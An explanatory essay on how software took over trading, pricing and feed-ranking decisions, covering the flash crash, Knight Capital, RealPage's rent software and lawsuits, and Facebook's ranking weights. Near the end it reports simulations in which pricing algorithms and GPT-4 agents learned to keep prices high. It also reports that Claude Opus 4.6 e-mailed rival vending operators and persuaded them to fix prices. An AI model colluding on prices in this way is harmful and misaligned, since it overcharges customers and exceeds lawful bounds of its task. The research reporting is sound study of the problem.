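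The SEC deliberately and publicly favoured automatic execution over manual response when it adopted Rule 611, after a hearing and two rounds of comments. But its stated aims were better prices and faster service for investors, and it did not order anyone to stop making trading decisions. The SEC proposed repealing the rule in 2026.

### The Hybrid Market

The New York Stock Exchange asked to automate more of its trading in February 2004, the same month the SEC first proposed Regulation NMS, so it had its own reasons to automate. Two former executives recall those reasons in *The Hybrid Market* (Pastina and Labovitz, 2017). Louis Pastina was one of the automated system's main architects.

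The exchange's managers considered a bigger trading floor and studied how clerks entered trades. They counted more than 45 million keystrokes on a typical day, an average of two per second for each person. In the busiest shares, clerks typed seven or eight keystrokes per second, and no one could type 20. Many customers didn't want an auction, because someone buying 100 shares at the advertised price gained little from waiting for brokers to call out better ones. The managers decided that a larger floor would cost too much and, in the two men's words, "gave in on the auction requirement".

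The SEC approved the Hybrid Market on 22 March 2006. Its order, published in the Federal Register (2006), the US government's official journal, let floor brokers take part in automatic trading by placing their customers' orders in electronic files. Specialists could use algorithms to quote and trade if they kept records of every message and hired independent auditors to check the algorithms each year. After certain large price moves, automatic execution would stop at "liquidity replenishment points", which gave people on the floor a chance to step in.

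The order also addressed the rule against specialists trading ahead of customers' orders they knew about. Under the exchange's proposal, a specialist would not count as knowing about an order that only the specialist's algorithm had received, as long as the algorithm's design kept later orders from affecting its messages. Specialists remained responsible for these algorithms without seeing every order the algorithms handled.

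The exchange completed the conversion by the middle of 2007, after more than 200 software releases. Giving up the auction for electronic orders comes close to explicit delegation, since the managers knew that people would no longer handle those trades individually. Pastina and Labovitz say the managers kept the floor because people there can notice when something looks wrong and intervene. The two men helped build and regulate this arrangement, so they are not neutral judges of it. People still work on the floor, although the securities industry association SIFMA (2020) noted that it closed on 23 March 2020 during the Covid-19 pandemic.

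### A race measured in millionths of a second

Once programs were competing with one another, firms needed theirs to be faster than their rivals' programs, not just faster than a person. Firms rented space for their computers inside the exchanges' data centres, where a single rack could cost up to $15,000 a month. They leased microwave links between Chicago and New Jersey because signals travel about a third more slowly through optical fibre than through air. At the Chicago futures exchange, the cables to the computers nearest the trading system were coiled so that nobody gained from having a shorter one.

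Ordinary market data doesn't show how often firms race, because it leaves out failed attempts. If a firm tries to buy at a stale price and arrives too late, the order book doesn't change. Aquilina and colleagues obtained all the messages, including failed ones, from the London Stock Exchange for nine weeks in 2015. They found an average of 537 races per day, or about one a minute, in each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies. The winner most commonly beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). MacKenzie reports that a program can act on machine-readable news at least a quarter of a second faster than a person, a lead at least 25,000 times as long as a 10-microsecond gap.

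These races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares, and six firms won 82% of them. The average race was worth only about £2, but together the races cost investors about £4.20 for every £100,000 traded. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolated from these results to estimate that such races were worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. That figure is less certain than the London ones because other exchanges have different rules and mixes of traders.

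The race comes from rules that date from when people did the trading. Exchanges process orders one at a time and favour the earliest. This mattered less when a fraction of a second was too short to notice, but a computer can always tell which message arrived first. An exchange could instead collect orders over a short interval and match them together at a single price, so that arriving a microsecond earlier would bring no advantage. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing these races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. People still would not make the decisions if the intervals lasted only a fraction of a second.

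Nobody can say exactly how much trading is automatic, because orders usually carry no public label showing whether a person or a program sent them. Hendershott and colleagues estimated automatic trading at about a third of US volume in 2008. By 2014, according to MacKenzie, computers generated most orders for American and European shares. High-frequency trading alone made up roughly 55% of US share volume, according to estimates from around 2016.

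These figures combine different kinds of delegation. A fund manager may still decide to buy 100,000 Apple shares and leave only the execution to software, which splits the order into as many as a thousand pieces and chooses when and where to send each one. The software has then replaced the floor broker. In a high-frequency firm, people design the strategy but don't choose any of the shares that the program buys.

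### What investors gained

The best evidence that automation saved investors money comes from autoquote, which the New York Stock Exchange introduced in different shares at different times in early 2003. This allowed Hendershott and colleagues to compare shares that already had it with shares that did not, separating the effect of automation from market-wide changes. In large companies' shares, autoquote led to more algorithmic trading and narrower spreads. The study found no clear effect for smaller companies, though its method was less able to detect one there.

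Investors shared the benefit with the firms that posted quotes. These firms earned more from each trade after autoquote, even though spreads had narrowed, because they lost less to better-informed traders. Hendershott and colleagues suggest that few firms had good algorithms at first, so the ones that did faced little competition.

Aquilina and colleagues point out that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were racing over microseconds. The evidence for replacing slow manual processes with software is therefore much stronger than for making fast software faster. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) found that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types might make periods of stress worse.

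### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in about five minutes and recovered almost as quickly. An investigation by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) traced the start of the fall to one large sale. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' explanation and adds an analysis of every trading account in the E-Mini market.

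At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall in prices. Someone at the company had set a program to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no price limit and no minimum time for completing the sale. Fifteen years earlier, the company would have telephoned a member of the Chicago exchange, and a broker would have shouted or signalled the order to a crowd of traders (MacKenzie, 2015, *Mechanizing the Merc*). A broker who saw prices collapsing could have called back to ask whether to continue.

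For several minutes, other programs and traders bought the contracts. But firms that buy and sell within the day rarely hold many contracts for even an hour. Kirilenko and colleagues found that together these firms never held more than about 6,000, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. From about 2:41, programs that had bought the contracts tried to sell them, often to one another.

This trading raised the volume, which sped up the fund's sales. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, a 9% target meant selling 1,800 in the next. If the volume rose to 100,000 because programs were passing contracts back and forth, the target became 9,000, although there were no more real buyers than before. A person might have recognised that the extra volume did not come from new buyers, but the program's instructions did not account for this.

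By 2:45:28, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, less than 1% of the amount available that morning. At that moment the exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds because the next set of automatic sales would have moved the price by more than six index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then set a new starting price by auction. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price rose by more than 40 points over the next three minutes, according to CME Group, which owns the exchange.

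Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Some firms' programs had reached their built-in risk limits and shut down, and human supervisors had switched others off. These precautions were sensible for a single firm, but together the shutdowns emptied the order books. In some shares, the only quotes left were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had been trading at about $40, sold for one cent, and shares in the auction house Sotheby's went from $34 to $99,999.99. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

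People disagreed about how much blame the fund's program deserved. In its reply to the official report, CME Group (2010) said that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was running. These percentages understate the order's size, because much of the volume came from firms that were buying contracts and reselling them moments later. The order was far larger than the 6,000 contracts those firms were willing to hold. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said that there was "no one culprit" and pointed to nervous markets and bad economic news from Europe (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*).

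High-frequency traders didn't start the crash by changing their behaviour. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between these traders' buying and selling and price changes stayed the same as on the previous three days, whereas the relationship for slower market makers changed. The E-Mini market didn't require either group to keep buying. Markets run by people can also crash. In October 1987, when people still made most trades on the New York floor, American share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day.

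### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest market makers in American shares, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight had written new software for handling small investors' orders, but a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. That server still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused a setting that switched the old code on. The old code could no longer recognise when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than four million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

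Nobody could have judged those trades one at a time, but 45 minutes was long enough for someone to shut the system down. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to the problem, but the firm didn't treat such messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff looked for the fault while the system was still running. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the old code run there too.

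The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013 for breaking a rule, adopted after the flash crash, that required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders. Knight's staff had the authority and the time to intervene, but they had no clear procedure for doing so and didn't understand what the system was doing.

### The controls that people kept

Exchanges and regulators have kept several ways to limit or stop automated trading. The best known are circuit breakers, which pause a whole market after a large fall. American exchanges introduced them after the 1987 crash. Under the current rules, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

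After the flash crash, Chilton called for wider use of circuit breakers and for limits on how far prices could move. In 2013, exchanges began to introduce price bands for individual shares, which prevent a share from falling from $40 to a cent within seconds, as Accenture's did in the crash. Each band is set around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, trades must be within 5% of that average during most of the day. If a share's price remains at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes.

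Other controls act before an order reaches the market. A broker's system can reject an order that is too large, too far from the current price or beyond the customer's credit limit. Many firms also have an off switch that cancels their outstanding orders and blocks new ones.

With all of these controls, people make decisions about the system rather than individual trades. They set limits such as the 7% threshold or the maximum order size in advance, when they have time to discuss them, and software usually applies them. Even the five-second pause in 2010 began without anyone at the exchange ordering it. An off switch leaves more to human judgement, but it stops good trades along with bad ones, and if many firms use theirs at once, customers may have nobody to trade with.

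Trading pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, price bands led to 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. Traders struggled to work out what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held weren't trading.

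## Algorithmic pricing: from recommended prices to accepted prices

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to recommend or set prices. Unlike human share traders, who are too slow to compete with programs, most sellers have hours or days to set a price, so speed alone can't explain why software took over their decisions. In apartment rentals, the best-documented case, managers could reject each day's recommendation, but rejecting it took more work than accepting it.

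### Airline seats

In the early 1970s the British airline BOAC offered cheap fares to people who booked at least three weeks ahead. A cheap ticket could fill an empty seat, but it could also displace a business traveller who would have booked later at full fare. Ken Littlewood, who worked for the airline, proposed a rule for this in *Forecasting and Control of Passenger Bookings* (1972). The airline should sell a cheap seat only while its fare is at least the full fare times the chance that a full-fare buyer will want it:

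$$f_{\text{cheap}} \ge f_{\text{full}} \times \Pr(D \ge s)$$

Here *s* is the number of unsold seats and *D* is the number of full-fare buyers still to come.

Suppose a plane has 100 seats, the fares are $100 and $250, and the airline expects about 30 full-fare buyers, with a standard deviation of 10. When 40 seats are left, the chance that full-fare buyers will want all of them is 16%. Holding one of those seats back is worth about $40 on average (16% of $250), so the airline should sell it for $100. At 33 seats the chance is 38% and the seat is worth $96, so the airline should still sell. At 32 seats the chance is 42% and the seat is worth $105, so it should stop, having sold at most 68 seats at $100 and kept the other 32 for full-fare buyers.

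People still supplied the fares and the forecast. An analyst who knew that a football final would bring in late bookings could raise the forecast from 30 to 45, and the rule would protect 47 seats. Analysts could also close the cheap fare. Such methods became known as yield management. As airlines added fares and flights, analysts could no longer look at every departure, and by the late 1980s American Airlines had a system that set the limits itself and referred unusual flights to an analyst. *Yield Management at American Airlines* (Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, 1992) put the benefit at $1.4 billion over three years. The airline came close to delegating explicitly, since it built the system to make routine decisions and chose which exceptions its analysts would see.

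### A $23 million book about flies

In April 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 textbook, on Amazon. Used copies started at about $35, but the two sellers with new copies were asking $1.7 million and $2.2 million. Eisen followed the prices for several days, worked out the cause, and explained it in a blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

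One seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, which made its copy the cheapest by a small margin. The other charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't own a copy and planned to buy the first seller's if a customer ordered, so it needed a higher price to make a profit. Either rule would have been harmless against a seller with a fixed price, but together they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.27, each time both sellers updated.

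The sellers updated their prices about once a day. At that rate, a price of $135 takes about 51 rounds, or just over seven weeks, to reach $23.7 million. The price peaked on 18 April. The next day the first seller cut its price to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and the second seller's price soon fell to $134.97, or 1.270589 times the first seller's price.

Each seller had let a program set its price, but neither had chosen the combined effect of the two rules. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the rise. Eisen noticed the problem because the prices were absurd. Two programs that settled on prices 10% too high could have gone unnoticed for years.

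### How RealPage recommended rents

Rent-setting software has roots in the airline industry. Jeffrey Roper, who helped design one of the main programs, had worked on pricing at Alaska Airlines in the 1980s. He told ProPublica, for its 2022 investigation *Rent Going Up? One Company's Algorithm Could Be Why*, that one reason to move pricing away from the buildings was that leasing agents had shown "way too much empathy" for renters. At least one designer therefore intended to take the decision away from the people who met the tenants.

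The program was YieldStar, now owned by RealPage, a Texas company that estimates it has at least 80% of the US market for this kind of software. Most public detail about how YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management, worked comes from the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), which contains the amended complaint against RealPage and six large landlords. The complaint quotes internal documents and testimony, but it presents one side's case, and RealPage later settled without admitting wrongdoing.

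Littlewood's rule needed only the airline's own bookings, but RealPage also collected confidential information from competing landlords. Every night its pricing programs received the rent each tenant actually paid after discounts, the length and status of each lease, and the number of people who had visited or applied. The two programs covered about 3 million apartments. Landlords who used RealPage's other products agreed to share similar data, which gave it data on more than 16 million in total. Its staff also made over 50,000 calls a month to ask landlords about rents and vacancies.

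The newer program turned this into a price in several steps:

1. Three or four times a year, RealPage trained models of supply and demand on millions of past leases and applications.
2. Each night, the program forecast how many apartments of each type in a building would fall vacant and how many people would apply.
3. It compared actual leasing with the forecast and recommended a different rent if the two were out of balance. Even if they were in balance, it recommended an increase when rents at similar buildings nearby had gone up.
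4. To decide how large the change should be, it estimated how many leases the building would gain or lose at each possible rent, again using competitors' data.
5. Once a manager had entered a rent for that type of apartment, the program priced each unit, allowing for its view, how long it had stood empty and when the lease would end.

Some of these steps favoured higher rents. The program calculated a range from competitors' rents and could recommend a price above that range but never below it. In the last step, it raised the price of leases that would expire when many other apartments were due to become vacant, but never lowered the price of leases that would expire when few were. This adjustment applied whether or not the manager had accepted the recommendation. According to the Department of Justice, competitors' data would therefore have affected rents even if a landlord overrode every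 recommendation.

### Why accepting was easier than refusing

Property managers had to review the day's recommendations by 9:30 each morning. They could accept a recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or enter another figure. They could accept all the recommendations at once but had to refuse them one at a time, with a written reason for each refusal. RealPage wanted the reason to be a fact that the model couldn't have taken into account, such as building work next door, rather than a preference for a different price.

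The reasons went to a pricing advisor, usually a RealPage employee. If the advisor disagreed, the dispute went to the regional manager, typically the property manager's boss. A property manager who wanted to cut a rent by $40 to fill an empty apartment might therefore have to defend the decision to a superior, but accepting an increase required no explanation. Some landlords used their own advisors, whom RealPage required to take a multi-day course and pass an exam. One client complained that RealPage had almost "made it hard to do anything but" accept.

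This design also had a business case. The clients who paid for advisors had agreed to judge the software by revenue growth rather than occupancy, and one of them told RealPage that the checks stopped managers from acting on emotion. A written reason can also expose a careless override. But nobody had to give a reason for accepting a recommended price, so the system scrutinised mistaken overrides but not mistaken acceptances.

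A setting called auto-accept let many recommended price changes take effect by default, without a manager's morning review. Its standard limits were 3% a day and 8% a week, so a $2,000 rent could rise by up to $60 in a day and $160 in a week without anyone approving it. With "partial" auto-accept, a recommended rise of 5% against a limit of 4% went through as a rise of 4%.

Landlords could change the limits on auto-accept or switch it off, but RealPage trained its advisors to talk them out of it. The training material quoted by the Department of Justice describes introducing the feature and building enough trust that clients would let it run with "very wide parameters", meaning "accept all recommendations". If a landlord didn't want auto-accept, the advisor was to suggest turning it on with limits of 0%, so that it accepted no changes. The landlord then only had to decide how far to widen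 the limits.

RealPage had planned this sequence and written down where it should end, although from the landlord's side it resembles drift, since each step was small and the first changed nothing. Some landlords also knowingly decided how much pricing to hand over. In 2018, for example, the head of revenue management at Greystar, the country's largest landlord, told a competitor her company's standard auto-accept settings, including the days of the week on which it used them.

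### How often landlords accepted

RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1% of it. By that measure, landlords accepted between 40% and 50% of recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023. Former employees had told ProPublica that the figure was as high as 90%. The Department of Justice argues that the narrow definition understates the software's influence, and gives two wider ones:

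| Final rent within | On a $2,000 recommendation | Share of final rents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 | 40–50% |
| 2.5% | $50 | nearly 60% |
| 5% | $100 | more than 85% |

The widest measure is weaker evidence of acceptance than it seems, because it includes some refusals. If yesterday's rent was $2,000, the software recommends $2,060, and the manager refuses and keeps $2,000, the final rent is only 2.9% below the recommendation and counts towards the 85%. Rents also change slowly, so a manager without the software might often have set a rent within 5% of its recommendation.

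The narrow measure has the opposite fault. A manager who is shown $2,060 and settles on $2,035 falls outside the 1% band, though she might have stayed at $2,000 without the recommendation. The measure also leaves out later adjustments to individual apartments. Landlords clearly departed from the recommendations often, but acceptance rates don't measure how far the software moved rents.

### RealPage's defence

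RealPage denies wrongdoing and says its customers make "informed, independent pricing decisions". Its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, argues that the confidential data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, because the rents tenants pay are typically lower than the advertised ones. When the government sued, the company called the allegations "baseless", according to Multifamily Executive's *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Alleged Algorithmic Pricing Scheme*.

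The argument about advertised rents is plausible but incomplete. A landlord who sees a competitor advertise $2,100 may not know that its tenants pay $1,950 after discounts. But a landlord who knows the actual rent also knows there's no need to go below $1,950, and a program that never recommends a rent below the competitors' range ensures that the landlord doesn't.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, found some evidence of both better-informed pricing and coordination. Buildings that adopted pricing software raised rents faster in good times and cut them faster in bad ones, as a landlord with better information would. But coordination between users explained the pattern of rents better than independent pricing did, and Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that it added about $25 a month to the average rent. The White House Council of Economic Advisers (2024)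 estimated $70 a month for apartments priced by such software. Both figures are uncertain, as the gap between them suggests.

### The lawsuits and the new laws

The federal government and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added the six landlords in January 2025. They alleged that the landlords had illegally shared confidential information and agreed to align their prices by using the same software as its maker intended. The government proposed a settlement with RealPage on 24 November 2025. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms, several of which deal directly with how the software treated refusals:

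| | As alleged | Under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors' confidential data in daily pricing | Used in nearly every step | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
| Confidential data for training models | Updated several times a year | At least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Auto-accept | On, with limits RealPage had preset | Each landlord sets the limits |
| Refusing a recommendation | Written reason and review by an advisor | RealPage may not impede it or reward acceptance |
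| Limits on recommended rents | Firm at the bottom, flexible at the top | Equally flexible in both directions |

The settlement lasts seven years unless the government ends it early, and a monitor will check compliance for three years. RealPage paid no penalty and said the agreement mostly covered changes it was already making. The American Antitrust Institute asked in *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) how the terms would prevent coordination if RealPage could still recommend above-market rents. A federal judge nevertheless approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026).

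The settlement still allows software to set prices. A landlord can let auto-accept run within limits as wide as it likes, but the landlord must now choose those limits itself, which makes the arrangement more like explicit delegation. The government's later agreement with Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments, follows the same approach. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Willow Bridge may use its own pricing program or somebody else's, as long as the program doesn't use other landlords' confidential data. After another landlord, Pinnacle, settled in September 2026, Multifamily Dive reported that only Camden Property Trust had yet to settle with the federal government.

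Renters sued separately. In May 2026, Camden and ten other owners agreed to pay them more than $218 million (Bloomberg Law, *Camden Property Trust, Others Ink $218 Million Price-Fixing Deal*, 2026). A court in Tennessee has approved settlements of nearly $360 million in all (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). A judge there ruled that, despite the settlements, five state attorneys general could still seek fines and court orders, but not damages for residents (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). North Carolina's own case was still active when WSOC-TV, a Charlotte television station, reported the approval of the federal settlement. RealPage has argued that the federal settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over, which they dispute (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

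Legislators have gone further than the federal settlement. Fortune (2025) reported that in October the governors of California and New York had signed laws against rent-setting software, and that cities including Philadelphia and Seattle had passed their own. New York's law bars landlords from using programs that combine information from several owners to recommend rents. California's law also covers other industries, and makes it illegal to coerce someone into adopting the price a shared algorithm recommends.

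### How programs can learn to keep prices high

RealPage's customers shared a supplier and pooled their data. Economists have also asked whether unconnected programs could arrive at high prices. US law punishes agreements to fix prices, but two sellers who each decide to avoid a price war may not have made an agreement.

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested pricing algorithms in a simulated market. Two programs sold similar products and set their prices simultaneously in each round. Each could choose from 15 prices and had access only to the prices both had charged in the previous round. Neither had information about demand or instructions to cooperate.

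The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each kept a table with an entry, *Q*, for every combination of last round's prices (the state, *s*) and its own next price (the action, *a*). The entry estimates the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation. After every round, the program updated one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

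Here π is the profit just earned, *s*′ is the new state, and δ is the weight on future profit, 0.95 in the main experiments. The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate. If the old entry is 5.00, the profit is 0.30, the best entry in the new state is 5.20 and α is 0.15, the new entry is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04. The programs mostly picked prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest entry.

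The pricing programs charged well above the competitive price. On a scale where 0% is the profit from ordinary competition and 100% is a monopolist's profit, their profits typically reached 70 to 90%. To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both returned to the old price over the next few rounds. The brief price war made undercutting unprofitable, which is how human cartels deter their members from cutting prices. Profits fell with more competitors but stayed high, at 64% with three programs and 56% with four.

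Learning this took the programs about 850,000 rounds in a typical experiment. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,300 years, and one that changed them every minute would need over a year and a half. Few owners would tolerate random prices for that long. Calvano and colleagues reply that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But the simulation would have to resemble the real market and competitor, and the competitor's program might work quite differently from the simulated one.

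Other economists doubt that the result would hold for better software. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined how the algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, changed what the programs learned from each round. A basic program learns only about the price it charged. If it also works out what it would have earned at other prices, given that customers buy less when prices rise, prices move towards the competitive level. Whether customers overpay could then depend on a design choice the seller does not know about.

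### German petrol stations

German petrol stations allow a test outside the laboratory because they must report every price change to the government. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark, Ershov and colleagues (2020) had no list of the stations that bought the software, so they counted a station as an adopter if at least two of three things changed suddenly at about the same time: how often it changed its prices, how large the changes were and how quickly it reacted to its competitors.

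Profit margins rose by about 9% on average at adopting stations that had competitors nearby. Adopting stations without local competitors had no such rise, which counts against the idea that the software was simply better at estimating what drivers would pay. The results were clearest in places with exactly two stations, where margins didn't change if only one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. That increase began only about a year after the second station adopted, as one would expect if the programs needed time to learn.

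This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, but it doesn't show how. Nobody outside the companies knows which algorithms the stations used. Stations may also have adopted software because of changes that affect margins on their own, such as new management. To reduce that problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the adoption rate across its brand, since head office's choice is less likely to reflect local conditions at one station. Head office's role also means that the person running the station may not have chosen the software.

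### Language models as price-setters

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, weaken the objection about learning time because their training covers a great deal about business before they set their first price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues used. In each round, an agent received the recent prices and profits, along with notes it had written to itself, and replied with a new price. Within 300 rounds, the agents were charging more than the competitive price.

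The wording of the instructions affected the prices agents set. Both versions asked for the highest long-run profit. One added that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales. Agents given the first version charged more, at times close to the monopoly price, and their notes showed more concern about price wars. A shopkeeper could easily write either sentence without meaning to choose between competing and colluding.

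These were small simulated markets with an early model, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. Later models have coordinated prices directly when they could send messages. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses, reported on a contest between vending machine operators that could e-mail one another. It had told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and the model e-mailed its competitors and persuaded them to charge the same prices.

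## Content ranking: how software came to choose what people see

A property manager could review a recommended rent before accepting it, but on a social network nobody reviews a user's feed before the user sees it. Software selects and orders the posts in about the time the app takes to open, and on Facebook alone it does this separately for more than two billion people.

### Why a feed needs an order

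Facebook users had more than a thousand posts a day that could appear in their feeds, according to three of the company's managers (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021, *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?*). Viewing a thousand posts for ten seconds each would take almost three hours. Most people stop long before that, so the order of the posts determines which ones they see.

The simplest order is newest first. Users can understand and predict it, but it favours accounts that post often and friends who happen to post just before the user logs in. A sister's wedding photos from the morning may appear below forty posts from a sports page.

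Newspaper editors also have more stories than space. An editor reads the stories and chooses one front page for every reader, and somebody can explain the choice if a reader complains. A ranked feed shows each user a different page, which no employee has read. Sorting a single day's posts by hand for two billion users, at one second per post, would take about 70 million people working eight hours each.

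### How a ranking system works

Facebook's original ranking formula, EdgeRank, added up what people had already done with a post. The Next Web (2011) described its three components as affinity, weight and time:

$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{e} u_e \, w_e \, d_e$$

Each *e* is an "edge", an action such as liking the post or commenting on it. *u* is affinity, which measures how close the viewer is to the person who acted, *w* is the weight for that type of action, and *d* shrinks as the action gets older. Only Facebook's staff knew the real values. If a comment had a weight of 4 and a like had a weight of 1, a close friend's comment from yesterday might add 0.9 × 4 × 0.5, or 1.8, and an acquaintance's like from a minute ago might add 0.2 × 1 × 1, or 0.2.

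Facebook replaced EdgeRank with machine learning in about 2011. Lars Backstrom, who managed the ranking engineers, later estimated that the new model contained as many as 100,000 weights, according to MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead*.

The newer systems predict what each viewer will do. Lada and colleagues describe the steps at Facebook:

1. The system collects the candidates, which are posts from the user's friends, groups and pages since the last login, plus older posts that the user missed or that have started a new conversation.
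2. A simple model cuts the list to about 500.
3. Larger models estimate how likely the user is to like each post, comment on it, share it and so on. Meta, Facebook's owner, says it has more than 100 prediction models.
4. The system combines the predictions for each post into one score and sorts the posts by score.
5. Further rules adjust the result, for example to avoid showing several videos in a row.

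In its basic form, the score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_np_n$$

Each *p* is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each *w* is the weight the company gives that reaction. Twitter published a formula like this in 2023. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that the software learns the probabilities from users' past behaviour, while platforms set the weights and change them frequently.

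Suppose a user could see either a friend's holiday photo or an article about a local tax rise. A like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 4.

| | Photo | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 8% |
| Chance of a comment | 2% | 3% |
| Chance of an angry reaction | 0% | 4% |
| Score if an angry reaction has a weight of 1 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Score if an angry reaction has a weight of 5 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

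The photo ranks above the article when an angry reaction counts as much as a like, but raising the weight of an angry reaction to five likes puts the article first. The order changes at a weight of 2. An engineer who changes the weight has seen neither post and doesn't know the user, yet the same change reorders millions of other feeds.

### Facebook's changing targets

Facebook began as a collection of separate profiles, and users decided whose to visit. In 2006 the company introduced News Feed, which gathered friends' updates on one page. The World Economic Forum's *Facebook's News Feed is 10 years old* (2016) reports that some users were so angry that they called the product manager, Ruchi Sanghvi, the devil. In 2009 Facebook added an algorithm to rank the updates. People now see the ranked feed when they open the app, and have to go to a different tab to see the newest posts first.

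*How Facebook Fills the Feed* describes several changes staff made to what the ranking favoured, often to repair the effects of an earlier change. In the early 2010s Facebook favoured likes and clicks, which produced a lot of clickbait, so it began to promote posts from professional news media. In 2018 it began to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", giving more weight to emoji reactions, long comments and reshares. Users then saw more posts from friends and family, but also much more divisive content.

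The best-documented single weight is the one Facebook gave the "angry" reaction. Nieman Lab (2021) summarised a Washington Post investigation based on documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Facebook had been counting each emoji reaction, including "angry", as worth five likes, on the theory that choosing an emoji took more effort and so showed a stronger response. An employee asked whether this would fill feeds with controversial posts. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news.

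Facebook eventually set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that users then got less misinformation and graphic violence, and used Facebook as much as before. The company could not be sure that usage would hold up until it made the change.

Staff therefore chose the weight, and some of them warned about the kind of content that would spread. Their warnings didn't address whether a person should decide what each user saw.

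Staff could also fail to control a post. Facebook might cut a harmful post's score in half to push it down the feed. But according to Nieman Lab, some posts had scores as high as a billion, and half that was still enough for first place.

### Twitter, now X

Twitter originally showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. When it introduced a ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen group of users, including nearly two million daily active accounts, on the old order to measure the difference. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used this group to show that ranking amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. A formula built from likes and replies can produce such a tilt without any explicit reference to politics if users react differently to different politicians, though the comparison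 couldn't establish that this was the reason.

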